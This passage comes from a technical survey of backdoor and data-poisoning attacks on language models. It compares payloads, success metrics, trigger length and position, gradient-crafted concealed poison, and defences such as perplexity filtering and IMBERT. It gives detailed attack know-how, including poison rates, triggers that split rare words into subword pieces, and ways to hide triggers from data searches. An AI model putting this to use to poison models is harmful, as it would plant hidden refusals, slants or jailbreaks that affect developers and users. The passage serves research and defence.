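Fendley and colleagues class a slant of opinion as a meta-task, a term they take from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who trained models to put a "spin" on their summaries and translations. Fendley and colleagues also describe an attack that used 100 to 500 politically slanted answers, after which the model showed the same bias on other subjects. In another attack, the poisoned model behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's prompt, for example to describe a certain politician negatively. This "virtual prompt" method has become a common starting point, and *Backdooring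 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows its way of measuring negative slant. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests whether a model has been poisoned, covers both a general shift in sentiment and hostility towards one named entity.

A refusal can be either a concrete task or a meta-task. The models that Mansurov and colleagues poisoned learned a single refusal sentence, which is a concrete task. They then used these models as teachers for other models, a process called distillation. Some of the students refused in different words, so only the meta-task "refuse" had carried over to them. A refusal backdoor could make a product useless to some of its users. The opposite payload, often called a jailbreak, makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

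Producing unsafe code is a meta-task if the attacker will accept any security flaw, and a concrete task if the attacker wants a particular one. Gibberish is perhaps the least demanding payload. In their pretraining attack, Souly and colleagues wanted the model to output gibberish of any kind, so no individual token had to be right.

### When is a written answer mislabelled?

Dirty-label poisoning, which replaces a text's correct label with a wrong one, is easy to recognise in a classifier's training data because each text has one correct label. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023), in *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, point out that the idea becomes ambiguous for generated text, because one input can have many acceptable outputs.

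Suppose the task is to summarise a news article about a new bridge. A checker would reject a paragraph on kidney disease as obviously wrong. An accurate summary that calls the bridge "wasteful" is harder to judge, particularly if the article quotes a critic who says the same. An accurate summary that leaves out the critic may be just as biased, but a checker who reads only that summary would probably accept it. Someone might notice the slant only by comparing hundreds of summaries and finding that every one about the bridge's builder was biased in the same direction.

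Other payloads raise similar doubts. Code with a security flaw may do exactly what the user asked for, so it can work correctly and still be dangerous. Refusing a harmless question is wrong, but checkers will disagree about which questions are harmless.

Fendley and colleagues suggest treating "clean label" as a matter of degree. They propose checking whether a human would give each poisoned example the same label as the attacker, then adding up the results. They call this measure "human label disagreement", although the printed formula counts agreements. For open-ended text, "the same label" would have to become something like "an answer the checker would accept", and checkers would differ on what they accept. Fendley and colleagues also note that collecting human labels is laborious, so researchers usually keep the changes to an example small and assume that its label still holds. That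 assumption is risky in text, where inserting the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### One backdoor for many tasks

A generator uses the same output layer and vocabulary for every task, whereas an encoder needs a new classification layer for each set of labels. A payload the generator learned from poisoned film reviews can therefore still appear when a user asks for a translation.

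Whether the trigger activates the payload in the new task depends on which rule the model has learned. If all the poisoned examples are film reviews, the model could learn to write the payload whenever the trigger appears, or only when it appears in a film review, since both rules fit the examples equally well. Poisoning several unrelated tasks makes the broader rule the simpler explanation, and instruction tuning gives the attacker a chance to do this. Fendley and colleagues call an attacker who doesn't know the victim's eventual task "task blind". They cite Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues as finding that backdoors from instruction tuning transfer between types of task.

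Some payloads are also more useful than others outside their original task. The output "positive" is useful to an attacker who wants a film review misclassified, but it makes no sense as a reply to a translation request. A refusal is plausible in response to almost any request, and a slant against a company can appear in any answer that mentions it.

### Target Match

The usual definition of attack success rate needs a test for whether the payload has appeared. For a fixed string, the obvious test is to search the output for the exact string, but this counts a payload with one wrong word as a complete failure. Jiang and colleagues introduced Target Match in 2023 to give partial credit. The tester selects a set of target phrases from the attacker's text, preferably ones that rarely occur in ordinary outputs, and measures how many of them the model writes:

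Target Match(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} (1/|T|) Σ_{t in T} 1[t appears in M(x)]

D is a set of test inputs, T is the set of target phrases, and M(x) is the model's output for input x. The last factor is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't. The tester calculates the score on triggered inputs, where the attacker wants it high, and again on clean inputs, where the attacker wants it low.

Suppose that there are four target phrases and five triggered inputs. Three outputs contain all four phrases, one contains two, and one contains none. The score on triggered inputs is

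(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.7

On five clean inputs, one output contains one of the four phrases and the others contain none, so the score is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05. Requiring all four phrases would give an ASR of 60% on the triggered inputs and 0% on the clean ones.

Because Target Match gives partial credit, attacks of very different severity can get the same score. The score would be 0.5 if every output contained exactly two of the four phrases, but also if half of the outputs contained all four and the other half contained none. The second attack is much more serious when the payload only works in full.

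The Target Match score also depends on the choice of phrases. In the 2023 experiments, the payload contained 12 medical terms, and the test data were news articles, bills, encyclopaedia entries and emails. An unpoisoned model would hardly ever write those terms, so almost any match was due to the poison. A real attacker might prefer ordinary words, which would give an unpoisoned model some matches too, so the tester would need to run that model on the same inputs and compare the two scores. Target Match doesn't apply to payloads without shared phrases, such as most slants of opinion.

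### Word overlap

Before Target Match, researchers had mostly borrowed their measures from translation and summarisation. ROUGE-1 compares the individual words of two texts, while BLEU also compares sequences of up to four words. A tester can compare the output with the attacker's target text to judge whether the attack succeeded, or with a correct answer to judge performance on clean inputs. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier study of poisoned translation and dialogue systems used BLEU as its only measure.

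Jiang and colleagues constructed examples to show how ROUGE can go wrong. In one of them, the payload is a five-word warning that the news is fake, followed by a correct summary of 17 words. Suppose that the attack fails and the model writes only the correct summary. All 17 of its words are in the 22-word target, so precision is 17/17 and recall is 17/22. ROUGE-1 combines the two:

2 × 1 × 0.773 / (1 + 0.773) ≈ 0.87

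A failed attack therefore gets a score of 0.87 out of 1. If the target phrase is the warning, Target Match is correctly 0.

ROUGE can also give a successful attack a low score. In another example, the task is to continue an unfinished email, and the payload is an unrelated eight-word medical sentence. The model finishes the email in 24 words and then writes the whole medical sentence. Recall is perfect, but precision is only 8/32, so the score is 0.4, less than half the failed attack's score.

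The same problem affects tests on clean inputs. If a model adds the false warning to every summary, even without the trigger, the backdoor is easy to notice. But the ROUGE-1 score against the correct summary is again 0.87, which a tester could mistake for good clean performance. Target Match on clean inputs would be 1.

BLEU has a similar weakness when the payload is a small change with a large effect. If an attacker tries to make a translation system drop the word "not" from a 25-word sentence and fails, the output still has a BLEU score of about 0.89 against the 24-word target, assuming "not" is well inside the sentence and no words repeat. Overlap measures are better suited to payloads that replace the whole answer.

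### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of m tokens w₁ to wₘ it is

p(w₁, …, wₘ)^(−1/m)

which is 1 for a text the model considers certain and higher for a less predictable one. Researchers mainly use it to check whether a poisoned model still predicts ordinary text well. It could also detect a nonsense payload, since random words are hard to predict, but a model that repeats one phrase endlessly may produce text with a very low perplexity.

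Perplexity is a misleading measure of whether a payload will appear because it averages over tokens. The 20-token sentence with a first token at 0.005 and the others at 0.999 has a perplexity of about 1.3, close to the minimum. A tester might conclude that the model is very likely to write the sentence, although the model would start it only once in 200 attempts. Low perplexity on clean text doesn't prove that a backdoor is well hidden either, because it measures how well the model predicts somebody else's text, not what the model writes itself.

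### Human raters and model judges

Opinions and refusals can take so many forms that string searches often miss them. Mansurov and colleagues first searched for the exact refusal sentence and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0% for every distilled student. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal, the ASR for one of those students was 85.5%. Ignoring capitals and punctuation in the string search did not help, and searching for general phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed real refusals and flagged answers that were not refusals.

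Human raters can recognise a refusal in any wording, but they are expensive and may overlook payloads that look like good answers. Someone who checks that a program works could miss a security flaw, and someone who reads a single slanted answer may find it reasonable. Researchers therefore often use people only to check an automatic judge. Mansurov and colleagues compared 50 of the judge's decisions with human labels and found that 49 (98%) agreed, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. Most of the student models also rarely refused, so a random sample would contain many easy cases with no refusal to recognise. A more convincing check used the original poisoned models, which refused with the exact sentence. There, the judge's refusal rate was within one percentage point of the rate measured by exact matching.

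A model judge's scores depend on what the tester tells it to rate. A judge that rates the negativity of an answer will give a high score to an accurate account of a famine, whether or not the model is poisoned. It may also count criticism of the wrong target. *ToxScreen* avoids this by having the judge rate only the sentiment towards the target entity, and by leaving out answers that don't mention it. However, leaving out those answers can make the success rate much higher than the share of all answers that carry the payload. If 20 of 100 triggered answers mention the entity and 18 of those are negative, the success rate is 90%, but only 18% of all the answers carry the payload.

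*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses GPT-5-nano to rate negativity from 0 to 10 and converts the average to a percentage. GPT-5-nano was chosen because the virtual-prompt attack had used GPT-4 in building its poison, and a different model gives a more independent rating. The percentage measures the average strength of the negativity, not the share of answers that are negative. An average of 50% could mean that every answer is mildly negative or that half of them are extremely negative. The same confusion can arise with the general definition of ASR by Fendley and colleagues, which averages scores between 0 and 1. They describe the intermediate values in one place as uncertainty about whether the attack succeeded and in another as the strength of the payload.

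### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now generally match the test to the payload, searching for strings when it is concrete and using a model judge when it is a meta-task. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reads success directly from a safety classifier's labels and uses a judge for a chatbot.

| Paper | Payload | Test on triggered inputs | Test on clean inputs |
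|---|---|---|---|
| *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* | Biased or harmful views | Model judge | MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated and reference text |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* | The attacker's chosen response | Share of outputs with that response | False positive rate, and METEOR, which compares output with a reference text |
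| Iwahana and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Share of outputs without refusal keywords | GPT-4o rates helpfulness |
| *ToxScreen* | A wrong safety label, or a slant | Label match, or model judge | The same test without the trigger, and general ability tests |
| *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* | A web address, or unsafe code | Search for the address, or for a code pattern | False positive rate, and GPT-5.2 rates the quality of comments |
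| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusal | GPT-4o-mini judges whether the output is a refusal | The same judge without the trigger |

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs for which the payload appears in the output. Classifier studies could often omit it, because a model that gave the target label to many clean inputs would lose accuracy. A generator can add a web address to every answer and still score well for quality, so the tester has to check its outputs on clean inputs for the payload separately.

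Some researchers still use the formulas designed for classifiers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines clean accuracy for language models as the share of "correct predictions" on clean inputs, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for an open-ended request with many good answers. For jailbreaks, it counts any response other than a refusal as a success. Iwahana and colleagues do much the same, searching the answers to 99 harmful requests for refusal keywords. An evasive or meaningless answer then counts as a successful attack, as does a refusal in unexpected words. The reported ASR may therefore be higher than the share of requests on which the model gave harmful help.

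## Do triggers built for classifiers work on generators?

On BERT, one meaningless word in the input activates a backdoor almost every time. Studies of generators disagree about whether one word is enough. Jiang and colleagues (2024) conclude that rare-word triggers are "ineffective in NLG tasks" (natural language generation). Yet Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, had already achieved success rates above 90% on translation systems with a single name as the trigger. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on chat models, report similar rates for a single-word trigger. The three groups used different models, training methods, payloads and amounts of poison, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

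### Two studies of small generators

Jiang and colleagues used the same two models in 2023 and 2024. T5-small, an encoder-decoder model with about 60 million parameters, summarised US congressional bills (the billsum dataset) and news articles (xsum). GPT-2, a decoder-only model, continued encyclopaedia articles (wikitext) and emails between Enron employees (aeslc). The payload was always the same two sentences of medical text. The main trigger was an unrelated passage about Mars, ranging from three words for the emails to three sentences for the bills. In the 2023 study, the trigger was about 4% as long as the average input for summarisation and 6% for completion. The attacker could add examples to the fine-tuning data but had no access to the model's weights.

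The 2023 study compared full fine-tuning with prefix-tuning, which trains only a few extra vectors. The scores below, for triggers at the start of the input, are Target Match scores, the average share of the payload's medical terms that appear in the output.

| Dataset and model | Tuning method | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum, T5-small | Full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
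| billsum, T5-small | Prefix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xsum, T5-small | Full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xsum, T5-small | Prefix | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| wikitext, GPT-2 | Full | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| wikitext, GPT-2 | Prefix | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| aeslc, GPT-2 | Full | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| aeslc, GPT-2 | Prefix | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With full fine-tuning, poisoning 1% of the data (about 190 bills or 570 news articles) was enough for summarisation. For completion, Jiang and colleagues write that the attacker needs at least 5%. At 5%, scores were only 0.04 and 0.21 when the trigger came first, but 0.61 and 0.66 when it came at a random position.

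Jiang and colleagues conclude that summarisation is easier to attack than completion. But they used T5-small for all the summarisation and GPT-2 for all the completion, so the difference could equally come from the model. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain it, because 5% of the wikitext data is 466 examples, more than twice the number that was enough for the bills.

T5-small was slightly easier to poison with full fine-tuning than with prefix-tuning, while GPT-2 was much easier to poison with prefix-tuning. The learning rate was 500 times higher for prefix-tuning (0.01 compared with 0.00002). Prefix-tuning generally needs a higher rate because it trains so few parameters, but GPT-2 may have learned too slowly under full fine-tuning to pick up the backdoor.

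The attacks only slightly reduced performance on clean inputs. The largest loss under full fine-tuning was on xsum, where a 1% poisoning rate lowered the ROUGE-1 score against the correct summaries from 0.33 to 0.30.

### A single rare word

In the most informative experiment on rare words, which is in an appendix to the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data by putting one rare word at the start of each poisoned bill. After full fine-tuning, T5-small reproduced the payload perfectly, with a ROUGE-1 score of 1.0 against the attacker's text. After prefix-tuning, the score was 0.12, barely above the 0.09 of an unpoisoned model. The experiment's title, "Simple Trigger Does Not Work", is accurate only for the prefix-tuned model.

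The 2024 study used only prefix-tuning. Jiang and colleagues compared the single rare word with the Mars passage at a poison rate of 5%, with the trigger at the start of the input. The rare word's success rate was around zero on billsum and wikitext, and much lower than the Mars passage's on the other two datasets. However, the plots they cite for billsum and wikitext are both labelled as summarisation. If the labels are right, the second dataset is xsum, not wikitext.

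The rare word also hid the backdoor less well on billsum. With more than 40 trained vectors, the Target Match score on clean bills was above 10% with the rare word and almost zero with the Mars passage. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model confused inputs with and without the trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model should then have written the medical terms about equally often for both.

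### Trigger length, position and virtual tokens

The extra vectors in prefix-tuning are also called virtual tokens, and the developer chooses how many to train. With the Mars passage as the trigger, the attack was generally more successful with more virtual tokens. On billsum, Target Match rose from 20% with 20 virtual tokens to nearly 100% with more than 40. Between 20 and 80 virtual tokens, it rose from 20% to 80% on wikitext and from zero to almost 100% on aeslc. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a larger prefix being better able to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. However, with the single rare word as the trigger, Target Match stayed near zero on billsum at every prefix size they tried.

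To test the effect of length, they repeated the rare word until it filled as much of the input as the Mars passage, then shortened it. They kept 50 virtual tokens and the same trigger position throughout. The longest version worked best, and cutting it to a quarter of its length reduced success on both completion datasets to almost zero. At equal length, the repeated word worked less well than the Mars passage for completion but about as well for summarisation, so the single word was weaker in summarisation because it was short, not because it lacked meaning.

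Jiang and colleagues also tried three positions for the trigger: at the start of the input, at a random place, and split into three pieces at random places. The start worked best for summarisation in both studies. For completion, splitting the trigger was generally best in the 2023 study, while the start was best on the emails in the 2024 study. The earlier email result was unstable. For prefix-tuning at 5% poison with the trigger at the start, the average was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.29 over only three runs, so the two studies may not disagree.

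For triggers at random positions, the 2023 scores levelled off as the poison rate rose. With full fine-tuning, Target Match on xsum was 0.97 at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On billsum it was 0.68 at 5% and 0.66 at 10%. A limit on input length would explain this, because a model that reads only the first part of a long bill doesn't receive a trigger placed after that point, however much poison it trained on. If so, the lower scores don't mean that T5-small is bad at recognising a trigger in the middle of a text.

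### Two defences against these attacks

The first defence that Jiang and colleagues tested filters the training data. A simple language model, which predicts each word from the few before it, scores how surprising each example is, and the developer deletes the most surprising 10%. This caught at most 10% of the examples with the Mars passage, about as many as deleting 10% of the data at random would catch. The filter did better against the repeated rare word on two datasets, catching 60% to 70% of the examples on billsum and about 20% on xsum. On the emails, it caught at most 1% with either trigger. Jiang and colleagues note that a stronger language model might filter better but would need more computation.

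The second defence, IMBERT, works on a model that is already poisoned. It deletes the input tokens that receive the most attention, on the assumption that they include the trigger. Its developers designed it for BERT, so Jiang and colleagues adapted it to the attention layers of T5-small and GPT-2. They also gave it an advantage by supplying the exact number of tokens in the trigger. It still deleted no more than 39% of the Mars tokens on billsum and no more than 13% of the trigger tokens in any other test. These figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented. Since shorter triggers worked less well, deleting 39% of one might weaken the attack considerably.

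### One name in a translation system

Chen and colleagues attacked English-to-German and English-to-Czech translation and news summarisation. Their main translation model was an encoder-decoder transformer, which they either trained from scratch on poisoned data or trained on clean data and then fine-tuned. The trigger was a surname that replaced a pronoun in the English sentence. The payload was an insulting word at the corresponding place in the translation.

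| Language and training | 0.02% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, from scratch | 90.3% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| German, fine-tuned | 31.3% | 68.3% | 76.5% |
| Czech, from scratch | 81.4% | 88.7% | 93.6% |
| Czech, fine-tuned | 35.6% | 71.0% | 78.8% |

Translation quality on clean sentences hardly changed. The attack also worked on 1,000 real tweets that already contained the surname, so no trigger had to be inserted. Its success rate on these tweets was 93.8% for the German model trained from scratch with 0.2% poisoned data.

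Chen and colleagues stress that their attack needed about a tenth of the poison rate of earlier attacks on classifiers. But the German training set has 4.5 million sentence pairs, so a 0.2% poison rate means about 9,000 poisoned examples, more than the whole SST-2 training set. The results for Czech are more impressive, because 0.02% of a million pairs is only 200 examples.

A longer payload was much harder to plant. When the German model had to output a fixed sentence instead of a single insulting word, the same surname at the same poison rate produced it in only 7.0% of the tweets. On the standard test sentences, the rate was 39.0% when the surname came first and 16.0% when it came last. Adding short training inputs that paired the surname with a random word raised the rate to as much as 53.3% on the tweets and 99.5% on test sentences that began with the surname. The surname could trigger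 a whole sentence, but the model needed different training examples to learn the connection.

A third payload was the end-of-output marker, which cuts the translation short. When the surname was the second word of a tweet, the translation stopped at exactly that point 88.2% of the time. This never happened when the surname was the first word, and those translations were almost as long as the tweets. The best position for a trigger therefore depends on the payload, which may be another reason why studies of trigger position disagree.

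Chen and colleagues also exploited the way translation systems split rare words into pieces. They poisoned 1,000 examples for each of three surnames with the same ending, and 12 other words with that ending became triggers too. Poisoning one surname alone did not have this effect, even with 10,000 examples. ONION, a defence that deletes words whose removal makes a sentence more predictable, detected the surnames with a recall of at most 3.9%.

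### One word in a chat model

*BackdoorLLM* covers larger and more recent models. Its data-poisoning experiments use LoRA adapters to plant five kinds of trigger in four chat models. The simplest attack, named after BadNets, uses a single word. Its success rates on triggered inputs were:

| Model | Wrong sentiment label | Fixed refusal | Slanted opinion | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 94.5% | 65.0% | 87.9% |
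| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100% | 91.5% | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 89.8% |

The refusal results are the clearest evidence that a single word can control generated text, because the poisoned models gave the refusal on at most 2.5% of inputs without the trigger. In the jailbreak tests, Mistral complied with about 84% of harmful requests before any poisoning, so a rate of 89.8% afterward is weak evidence that the trigger works. Llama-2-13B-Chat is a better test, since the poisoned model complied with 9.1% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. The sentiment results overstate the trigger's effect, because unpoisoned models gave the target label about half the time.

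Some triggers still failed on these models. One attack, based on a number such as "2024", slanted opinions in only 5% to 13% of cases. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the meaning of numbers isn't distinct enough for the models to associate them with a payload. That doesn't explain why the same attack made Llama-2-13B-Chat refuse 93.3% of the time. The other three models refused 45% to 58% of the time, so a trigger's success seems to depend on the combination of payload and model.

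### Why the results disagree

Of the possible reasons that classifier triggers fail on generators, tuning method has the most direct evidence. In the 2023 experiment on bills, an attack with the same model, rare word, payload and poison rate succeeded with full fine-tuning but failed with prefix-tuning. A likely reason is that full fine-tuning can change how the model represents the rare word, while prefix-tuning has to rely on the existing representation. However, this evidence comes from one dataset, and the learning rates also differed. Not every method that freezes the model blocks single-word triggers, since they worked with LoRA in *BackdoorLLM*.

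Trigger length also matters, at least for prefix-tuned models, where Jiang and colleagues varied it and kept the other settings fixed. A short trigger in a long input is a problem for some tuning methods but not all. One word is about 5% of a typical SST-2 sentence and less than 0.1% of a typical bill, but it was enough to make the fully fine-tuned T5-small output the payload for a whole bill. Rare-word triggers also worked on BERT with Yelp reviews, which are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so they don't need short inputs to work on classifiers.

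The payload affects success, since Chen and colleagues' rate on the tweets fell from 93.8% to 7.0% when they used a sentence as the payload instead of a word. *BackdoorLLM* also found differences between payloads, although it had to test for each in a different way, so its percentages are harder to compare. But the payload alone can't explain why the rare word failed on bills, because the fully fine-tuned model learned the same two medical sentences from the same trigger. A rare word might still work with prefix-tuning if the payload were a single word. Jiang and colleagues used the same payload throughout, so we can't tell from their data.

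A shortage of poisoned examples probably doesn't explain why the rare word failed on the prefix-tuned model. That model had nearly 1,900 poisoned bills, while Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of 81.4% with 200 examples on a Czech model trained from scratch. Their results also help separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the poison rate. In models trained from scratch, about 900 poisoned German pairs and 1,000 Czech ones gave similar success rates, 90.3% and 88.7%, although the poison rate was five times higher for Czech. In fine-tuned models, the success rates were 31.3% for German and 71.0% for Czech. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for a limited number of steps, so the German model, with its lower poison rate, was probably trained on fewer of the poisoned examples.

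Model size is the hardest cause to isolate. The chat models in *BackdoorLLM* have more than 100 times as many parameters as T5-small, but they also differ in tuning method, payload and instruction training. The paper's GPT-2 experiments edit the weights directly, so they don't provide a small model for comparison. Among the chat models, all five attacks slanted opinions more often on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than on the 7-billion one, but refusals showed no such pattern. Wan and colleagues also found that poisoning during instruction tuning was often more successful on larger models, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* takes the results of *BackdoorLLM* as an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. But the rare word worked on T5-small after full fine-tuning, so small size alone did not protect it. Separating size from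 tuning method would require testing the same rare word and payload on small and large models with both prefix-tuning and LoRA.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that rare words are ineffective triggers for text generation is therefore too broad, and their own 2023 result contradicts it. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a single rare word was a poor trigger for prefix-tuned T5-small and GPT-2 when the payload was a long passage. All the models in these experiments date from before 2025. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack is more recent, but its payload was gibberish, so the model did not have to reproduce any particular text.

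## How were gradients used to craft poison examples?

Jiang et al. and Chen et al. made their poisoned examples by simple rules, such as putting a surname into an English sentence and an insult into its translation. An attacker can also optimise the poisoned examples, searching for those that best train the model to respond to a chosen trigger or those that are hardest for the victim to detect.

Wallace and colleagues contrast their poisoning attack with one from 2019 that optimises the trigger without poisoning the training data. The 2019 attack searches for a string of unrelated words that makes an unpoisoned sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive. Nobody types such a string by accident, so the attacker has to add it to every input. In the poisoning attack, the attacker picks a phrase that people already use, such as a film title, and uses the search to change the training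 examples instead.

### A training run inside a search

Wallace and colleagues describe the attacker's problem on two levels. On the inner level, the victim trains a model on the clean and poisoned examples together and arrives at the weights

θ\* = the θ that minimises L_train(clean + poison; θ)

On the outer level, the attacker looks for the poison that minimises

L_adv(D_adv; θ\*)

D_adv is a set of sentences that the attacker writes to guide the search. For the attack on RoBERTa, it contained 50 negative sentences that mentioned the trigger phrase. The adversarial loss L_adv is low when the trained model labels these sentences as positive. If the attack generalises, the model will also label any other negative sentence with the phrase as positive.

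An exact solution would require a complete training run for every candidate. To compare 1,000 versions of one poisoned sentence, the attacker would have to fine-tune RoBERTa 1,000 times. Wallace and colleagues therefore replace the training run with a single step of gradient descent from the current weights θ, with learning rate η:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_train(θ)

They then measure the adversarial loss at θ′ instead of θ\*. If the step is small,

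L_adv(θ′) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η ∇L_adv(θ) · ∇L_train(θ)

With η = 0.01, an inner product of 20 lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.2, and an inner product of −20 raises it by the same amount. Kurita and colleagues used a similar inner product to adjust a model's weights, whereas Wallace and colleagues adjusted the training example so that its gradient points in the same direction as that of the adversarial loss. Training on a sentence without the trigger can therefore create a backdoor, because it changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on a sentence with the trigger.

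To improve a poisoned example, the attacker needs to know how changing it affects the adversarial loss at θ′. Since θ′ already depends on a gradient, the attacker must compute a gradient of a gradient, usually called a second-order gradient. This takes more computation and memory than computing the gradients used in ordinary training.

### Stand-ins for the victim's model

The single training step still starts from some set of weights, and an attacker who only poisons data can't see the victim's weights. Wallace and colleagues took their solution from an attack on image classifiers. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered training images so that a classifier would mislabel one particular photograph. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but the two-level problem is the same. Huang and colleagues simulated two training steps at a time, while earlier researchers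 had simulated 60 or more.

Huang and colleagues found that poison crafted on a single stand-in model fitted that model's weights too closely and failed on newly trained models. They therefore used 24 stand-ins at different stages of training and periodically restarted each one from new random weights. Poison that works on all of them is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

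Wallace and colleagues do much the same with text. They average the gradient over several unpoisoned models trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points. They also place the poisoned example among different random batches of clean examples, because the attacker can't predict which examples the victim will process together. In every experiment, they tested the finished poison on models trained with new seeds.

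The attacker still needs some knowledge of the victim's dataset and has to guess the architecture correctly, since Wallace and colleagues tested transfer only between models that shared an architecture but had different weights.

### One token at a time

Huang and colleagues could change each pixel slightly in the direction indicated by the gradient. Words can't change slightly, so Wallace and colleagues use the gradient to rank possible replacements. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate, and g the second-order gradient at that position. Swapping the tokens changes the adversarial loss by approximately

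(e′ − e) · g

Since e is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by e′ · g, where lower is better. If g is (0.5, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0), a candidate at (0, 1) would change the loss by about −1.5 and one at (1, 1) by about −1, so the first looks better.

This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word can be a large change. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the ranking to shortlist the 50 most promising tokens at a position. They repeat the simulated training step with each token and keep the one with the lowest adversarial loss. A single pass over a 20-token sentence requires 1,000 simulated training steps.

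To hide the trigger, the search starts from a sentence in D_adv that contains it and continues until every token of the phrase has been replaced. The result shares no token with the trigger, so a victim who notices strange predictions about a film can't find the poison by searching the training data for the title. The poison is easier to spot by reading it. The published examples for RoBERTa contain ungrammatical fragments where the title used to be, and some still call their subject a waste of time although their label is "positive", which makes them dirty-label poison by the usual definition.

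### What it costs to hide the trigger

Wallace and colleagues compared concealed poison with hand-written poison that contained the trigger. The hand-written sentences came directly from D_adv or a similar set, so they required no gradients. The study tested a classifier and two generators, making it one of the earliest direct comparisons between the two types of model.

| Victim | Clean training data | Payload | Hand-written poison with the trigger | Concealed poison |
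|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, an encoder | 67,439 labelled phrases and sentences | The label "positive" | 100% success with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| A decoder-only language model | About 50,000 Reddit comments | Negative text about a phone | Negative text from 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 examples |
| A translation model | 160,239 German-English sentence pairs | One wrong phrase | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples |

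RoBERTa's 49% success rate was for the James Bond title. Two other trigger phrases, the name of a research conference and the negative "this talentless actor", also worked, with varying success. Hand-written poison reached 100% for all three phrases. Gradients therefore helped the attacker hide the trigger but didn't make the attack stronger. For the James Bond title, hiding the trigger halved the success rate.

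The language model was trained on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned on Reddit comments. To test it, Wallace and colleagues prompted it with "Apple iPhone", generated 100 continuations by sampling each token from the ten most probable ones, and judged by hand how many were negative. With 100 continuations, an observed rate of 20% could reflect a true rate between about 13% and 29%. An unpoisoned model may also write some negative continuations, so the poison may account for less than 20%.

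The language model's concealed poison was easier to read than RoBERTa's. In the published examples, the search replaced the phone's name with other company and product names, which left mostly fluent complaints about the wrong product. A person checking the data might take them for careless comments.

In the translation experiment, one attack aimed to make the model translate the German word for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". A second attack turned "beef burger" into "fish burger". Wallace and colleagues wrote 36 test sentences and counted a success only when the exact wrong phrase appeared. They had to let concealed poison contain "coffee" or "burger", but still excluded the words that the attack was meant to change. They reached 150 examples by repeating the same poison several times. Removing duplicates would have undone much of the attack, since concealed poison only began to work above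 50 examples.

### Was generated text harder to poison?

Wallace and colleagues conclude that controlling the sentiment of generated text is harder than flipping a classifier's label. Their results support this, since the attack on the language model used three times as many concealed examples as the attack on RoBERTa, in a smaller dataset, and succeeded less than half as often. But the language model attack also had a less definite target, a negative tone instead of a single label.

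They describe translation as much harder still. They explain that each input has nearly one correct output, and that this close link is difficult to break. The results with hand-written poison don't support this, because just over 30 examples among 160,000 gave a 100% success rate. The close link may even have helped the attacker. If the clean data contain few sentences about iced coffee, little contradicts the poison, and the model has only one phrase to relearn. Concealing the poison was probably harder than in the other tasks, since the search had to alter both the German sentence and its English translation.

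The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the three experiments also differ in training data, payload and test. It does show that early attacks on generators could succeed without gradients when the attacker left the trigger in the poison examples.

### Three defences for a poisoned classifier

Wallace and colleagues tested three defences, all on RoBERTa. The simplest is to stop training early. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the film-title attack with hand-written poison kept rising slowly. Stopping sooner than usual weakens the backdoor but loses some accuracy. This defence requires no knowledge of the attack, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, and so can't tell when to stop.

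The second defence looks for concealed poison that isn't fluent English. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of each training sentence and inspected the least predictable first. After 622 of 6,970 sentences, or about 9%, they had found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. A random selection of that size would contain four or five. The filter misses many because film critics also write unusual sentences with equally high perplexity.

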